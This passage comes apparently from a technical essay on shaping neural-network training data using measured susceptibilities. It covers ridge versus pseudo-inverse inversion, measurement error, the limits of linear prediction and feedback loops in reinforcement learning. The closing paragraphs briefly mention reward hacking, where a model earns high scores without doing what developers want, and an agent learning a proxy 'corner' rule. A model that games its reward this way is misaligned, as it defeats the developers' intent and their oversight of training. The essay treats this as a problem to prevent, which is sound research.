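where r is a small positive number that the designer chooses. The table uses r = 0.01 and a true coupling of 0.1. Each result is the movement that the calculated change would really produce.

| Measured coupling | Change, pseudo-inverse | Result | Change, ridge | Result |
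|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 6.7 | 0.67 | 4.6 | 0.46 |

The ridge answer stays between 4 and 5, but even with a perfect measurement it reaches only half the target. More data would not remove this shortfall. A smaller r would reduce it but would also make the answer less stable.

The pseudo-inverse and the ridge version differ most when the coupling is near zero. If the coupling is exactly 0, the pseudo-inverse treats the target as unreachable and makes no change. If noise turns that 0 into 0.001, the calculated change jumps to 1,000, while the ridge version gives 0.1. Elliott and Murfet therefore warn that a good estimate of the response matrix can still give a bad estimate of its pseudo-inverse. A measurement error δ in the coupling c produces an error of order δ/c² in the inverse, so halving the coupling makes the error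 about four times as large. But they show that, with r fixed, the ridge inverse of the estimated matrix approaches that of the true matrix as the dataset grows. In the reward-model study, Wang and colleagues repeat the warning about the pseudo-inverse but use it without ridge regularisation, and they did not test whether adding it would have changed their results.

Wang and Murfet's published figures show how uneven the couplings can be. In the small language model from the induction experiment, the first component of the 16 heads' susceptibilities accounts for 95.8% of the variance and the second for 2.2%. Variance is proportional to the square of the coupling, so the second coupling is about 15% of the first. The table sets the strongest coupling to 1 and again uses r = 0.01.

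| Component | Share of variance | Relative coupling | Data change for a target of 1 | Part of target reached with ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.75% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 99% |
| 2 | 2.24% | 0.15 | 6.5 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.50% | 0.07 | 13.8 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.33% | 0.06 | 17.0 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 0.05 | 20.0 | 20% |

The other eleven components together account for 0.9% of the variance, so the weakest coupling is at most about 1/34 of the strongest. A measurement error of 0.05 on this scale would be a third of the second coupling and as large as the fifth. The first component mostly distinguishes word endings from the beginnings of words, and the induction circuit appears in the second, so the structures a designer cares about may well have weak couplings.

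Taking only the direction of the change from the formula and finding its size by trial works well when the target matches one component, as in the induction experiment. An error in that component's coupling makes the calculated change too large or too small but leaves the mixture of examples the same. The data pattern itself also contains errors, which adjusting the size cannot correct. When the target combines several components, an error in one coupling changes the balance between them, and therefore the direction. Ridge regularisation also changes the balance. With the settings in the table, a designer who asks for equal movement in components 1 and 5 would get 99% of the requested movement in component 1 and 20% in component 5.

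### Measuring one run and training another

The designers of a CT scanner know how X-rays pass through matter and can test the machine on an object of known density. For a large network, nobody has a known response matrix to compare with the estimated one. Wang and colleagues say that the relationship between their samples and the intended posterior is "not under good theoretical control". A sampler with a fixed step size has a bias that doesn't disappear with more draws, and the usual convergence proofs for such samplers rely on assumptions that singular models probably violate. Elliott and Murfet's theorem about the estimates concerns the limit of a growing dataset, and the size of the bias for a finite dataset is not well understood.

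Random error is easier to quantify. Wang and colleagues used 400 draws. If the draws were independent, an estimated correlation between an observable and one example's loss would have a standard error of about 1/√400, or 0.05, so a true correlation of 0.1 could easily appear as 0.05 or 0.15. Successive draws from a sampler usually resemble each other, which makes the error larger. A designer can halve the error by taking four times as many draws.

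Even a perfectly measured matrix would not determine what a training run produces. Scanning the same body twice gives nearly the same readings, but on the bracket task a new random start or data order alone could change which rule a network learned. The posterior is a function of the training distribution, but each run ends at a single setting of the weights. Even if gradient descent follows the posterior, which is uncertain, the data can only change how likely each outcome is.

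Better odds are still useful to a designer who can train several networks and tell which ones have the wanted structure. Suppose 30% of runs produce that structure and better data raises this to 50%. The chance that at least one of five runs has it rises from 83% to 97%. The designer then has to identify that run, and interpretability would complement patterning by helping to do so. For a very large model, five full training runs may cost too much.

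The response matrix also comes from one finished network and guides the training of another. In the reward-model study, both runs started from the same pretrained language model, so they probably had more in common than two runs from random weights would. The new run could still settle in a part of the landscape that nobody had measured.

Responses change during training as well. In the grid experiment in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, the susceptibilities shrank towards zero as the model adapted to all the densities in its training data. A designer who measured only the finished model would find weak couplings, and inverting them would give large changes to the data. Although the sizes were misleading, the contribution from critical cells ranked the densities in the same order throughout training, with the sparsest grids highest. That ranking correctly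 predicted the result of retraining, which supports using the measurements only for the direction of a change to the data. The particle experiment is a counterexample, because a sign change there made the direction wrong.

Online patterning would deal with both problems and remove the need to carry measurements from one run to another. This is the strongest argument for it, but no one has published a test of it, and every new measurement adds to an already large amount of computation.

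### How far a linear formula can reach

The formula treats each response as a straight line. In the earlier example with four draws from the posterior, the exact average for a share h of new data is

1 / (1 + e^(−60h))

which starts at 0.5 with a slope of 15 and then levels off towards 1. To raise the average to 0.9, the linear formula gives a share of 0.4/15, or 2.7%. The exact result at that share is only 0.83. If the designer measures the slope again at this point and corrects the share, the average reaches 0.89, and a third measurement takes it to 0.90. Repeated small corrections work here because the curve always rises. If it turned downwards, a designer who took one large step could end up further from the target than before.

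Published interventions are much too large for the linear formula to be reliable. With αβ at about 1.0 in the three-observable experiment, the formula predicted that the average Easy loss would rise by 2 and the average Hard loss would fall by 2. A loss cannot be negative, so the predicted fall was possible only if the Hard loss started above 2, but a reward model that gives both answers equal probability has a loss of only 0.69. In one of the bracket experiments, where the change was also large, an LLC fell although the calculation had indicated a rise.

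Wang and colleagues accept that their method operates outside the range where the theory offers guarantees. They use the formula for direction and call its success at this strength an empirical finding. Their accuracy figures support this for two of the three observables, with Easy accuracy falling and Hard accuracy rising as intended. The target also included a lower Normal loss, but Normal accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Accuracy and loss can move differently, so this doesn't prove that the Normal loss rose, but it gives no sign that the formula worked for that observable.

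The sizes of the predicted changes in loss were a poor guide to the sizes of the changes in accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested one other target over several seeds, (4, −1, −2) at a strength of 100. For this target, the formula predicts a fall of 0.8 in the Hard loss and a rise of 1.6 in the Easy loss, which are 40% and 80% of the changes predicted for the main target. The measured gain in Hard accuracy was 65% of the main target's, and the fall in Easy accuracy was 49%. The researchers had to retrain to find out that this target offered a better trade-off between Hard and Easy accuracy, because the formula could not show it.

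Wang and Murfet point to a precedent in chemistry called coherent control. Researchers first shine weak light on a molecule to find which of its modes of motion respond strongly. They then drive those modes with intense laser pulses, for example to break particular chemical bonds. The weak measurement shows which modes to drive, even though the intense pulses take the molecule far beyond the range in which its response is linear.

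Coherent control shows that a small test can guide a large intervention, and patterning depends on the same principle. But molecules of the same compound are identical, so a result from one sample applies to the next, whereas separately trained networks can differ in structure. Chemists can also try many pulses and keep those that work, while each trial of a patterning target requires another training run. The precedent is therefore more persuasive for small models, which can be retrained quickly, than for the largest ones.

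### When the model helps make its own data

So far, we have assumed that the training examples exist before training begins. But in reinforcement learning, a change in the data changes the model, which then changes the data again. An ordinary inverse problem, such as reconstructing the inside of a patient's body from a scan, has no such loop because the body does not change in response to the scan.

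*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* adapts singular learning theory by replacing the loss with regret, which is how much less reward a policy (the model's way of choosing actions) earns than the best possible policy. Wang and Murfet infer that the posterior can favour a simple policy over a more complex one with lower regret. In their example, an agent is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which is often in the corner of its environment. "Go to the corner" may be simpler to represent than "go to the cheese", so the agent may learn the corner rule even though that rule sometimes fails.

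Patterning suggests finding training situations that make the corner rule more complex or less successful. A designer might place the cheese elsewhere more often. But the agent's movements determine much of what it experiences. If it always heads for the corner, it will rarely reach cheese anywhere else, so the new situations will teach it less than their frequency suggests.

A simple calculation shows how much the loop can matter. Suppose the designer changes the data by d, and each unit of change leads the model to produce g further units of the same kind in the next round. The total change is

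d + gd + g²d + … = d / (1 − g), for g between −1 and 1

With a fixed dataset, g is 0 and the total is d. If g is 0.5, the loop doubles the designer's change, and if g is 0.9, it multiplies the change by ten. An error of up to 0.05 in either direction in the 0.9 puts the multiplier anywhere from 6.7 to 20. This is the same range as in the stability example, because both calculations divide by a small and uncertain number. If g is 1 or more, the changes keep growing until something outside the linear formula stops them. A negative g weakens the intervention.

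A designer could reduce the problem by having the model generate a batch of answers, freezing that batch, and applying the ordinary method to it before generating the next. The formula would then hold within each round, though it would not predict how the next batch will differ. Regret offers a more complete approach because it already depends on the situations a policy's actions lead to. Responses calculated from regret could therefore include some of the loop's effect, but neither patterning paper works out a response matrix for reinforcement learning.

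The reward-model study avoided the loop because its preference pairs were fixed in advance. The loop returns once a language model trains against the corrected reward model. Wang and colleagues propose choosing future observables from that language model's behaviour to target reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its developers want. To calculate the right preference data, they would need to know how changing the pairs alters the reward model, how the altered scores change the language model's answers, and how those answers feed back into its training.
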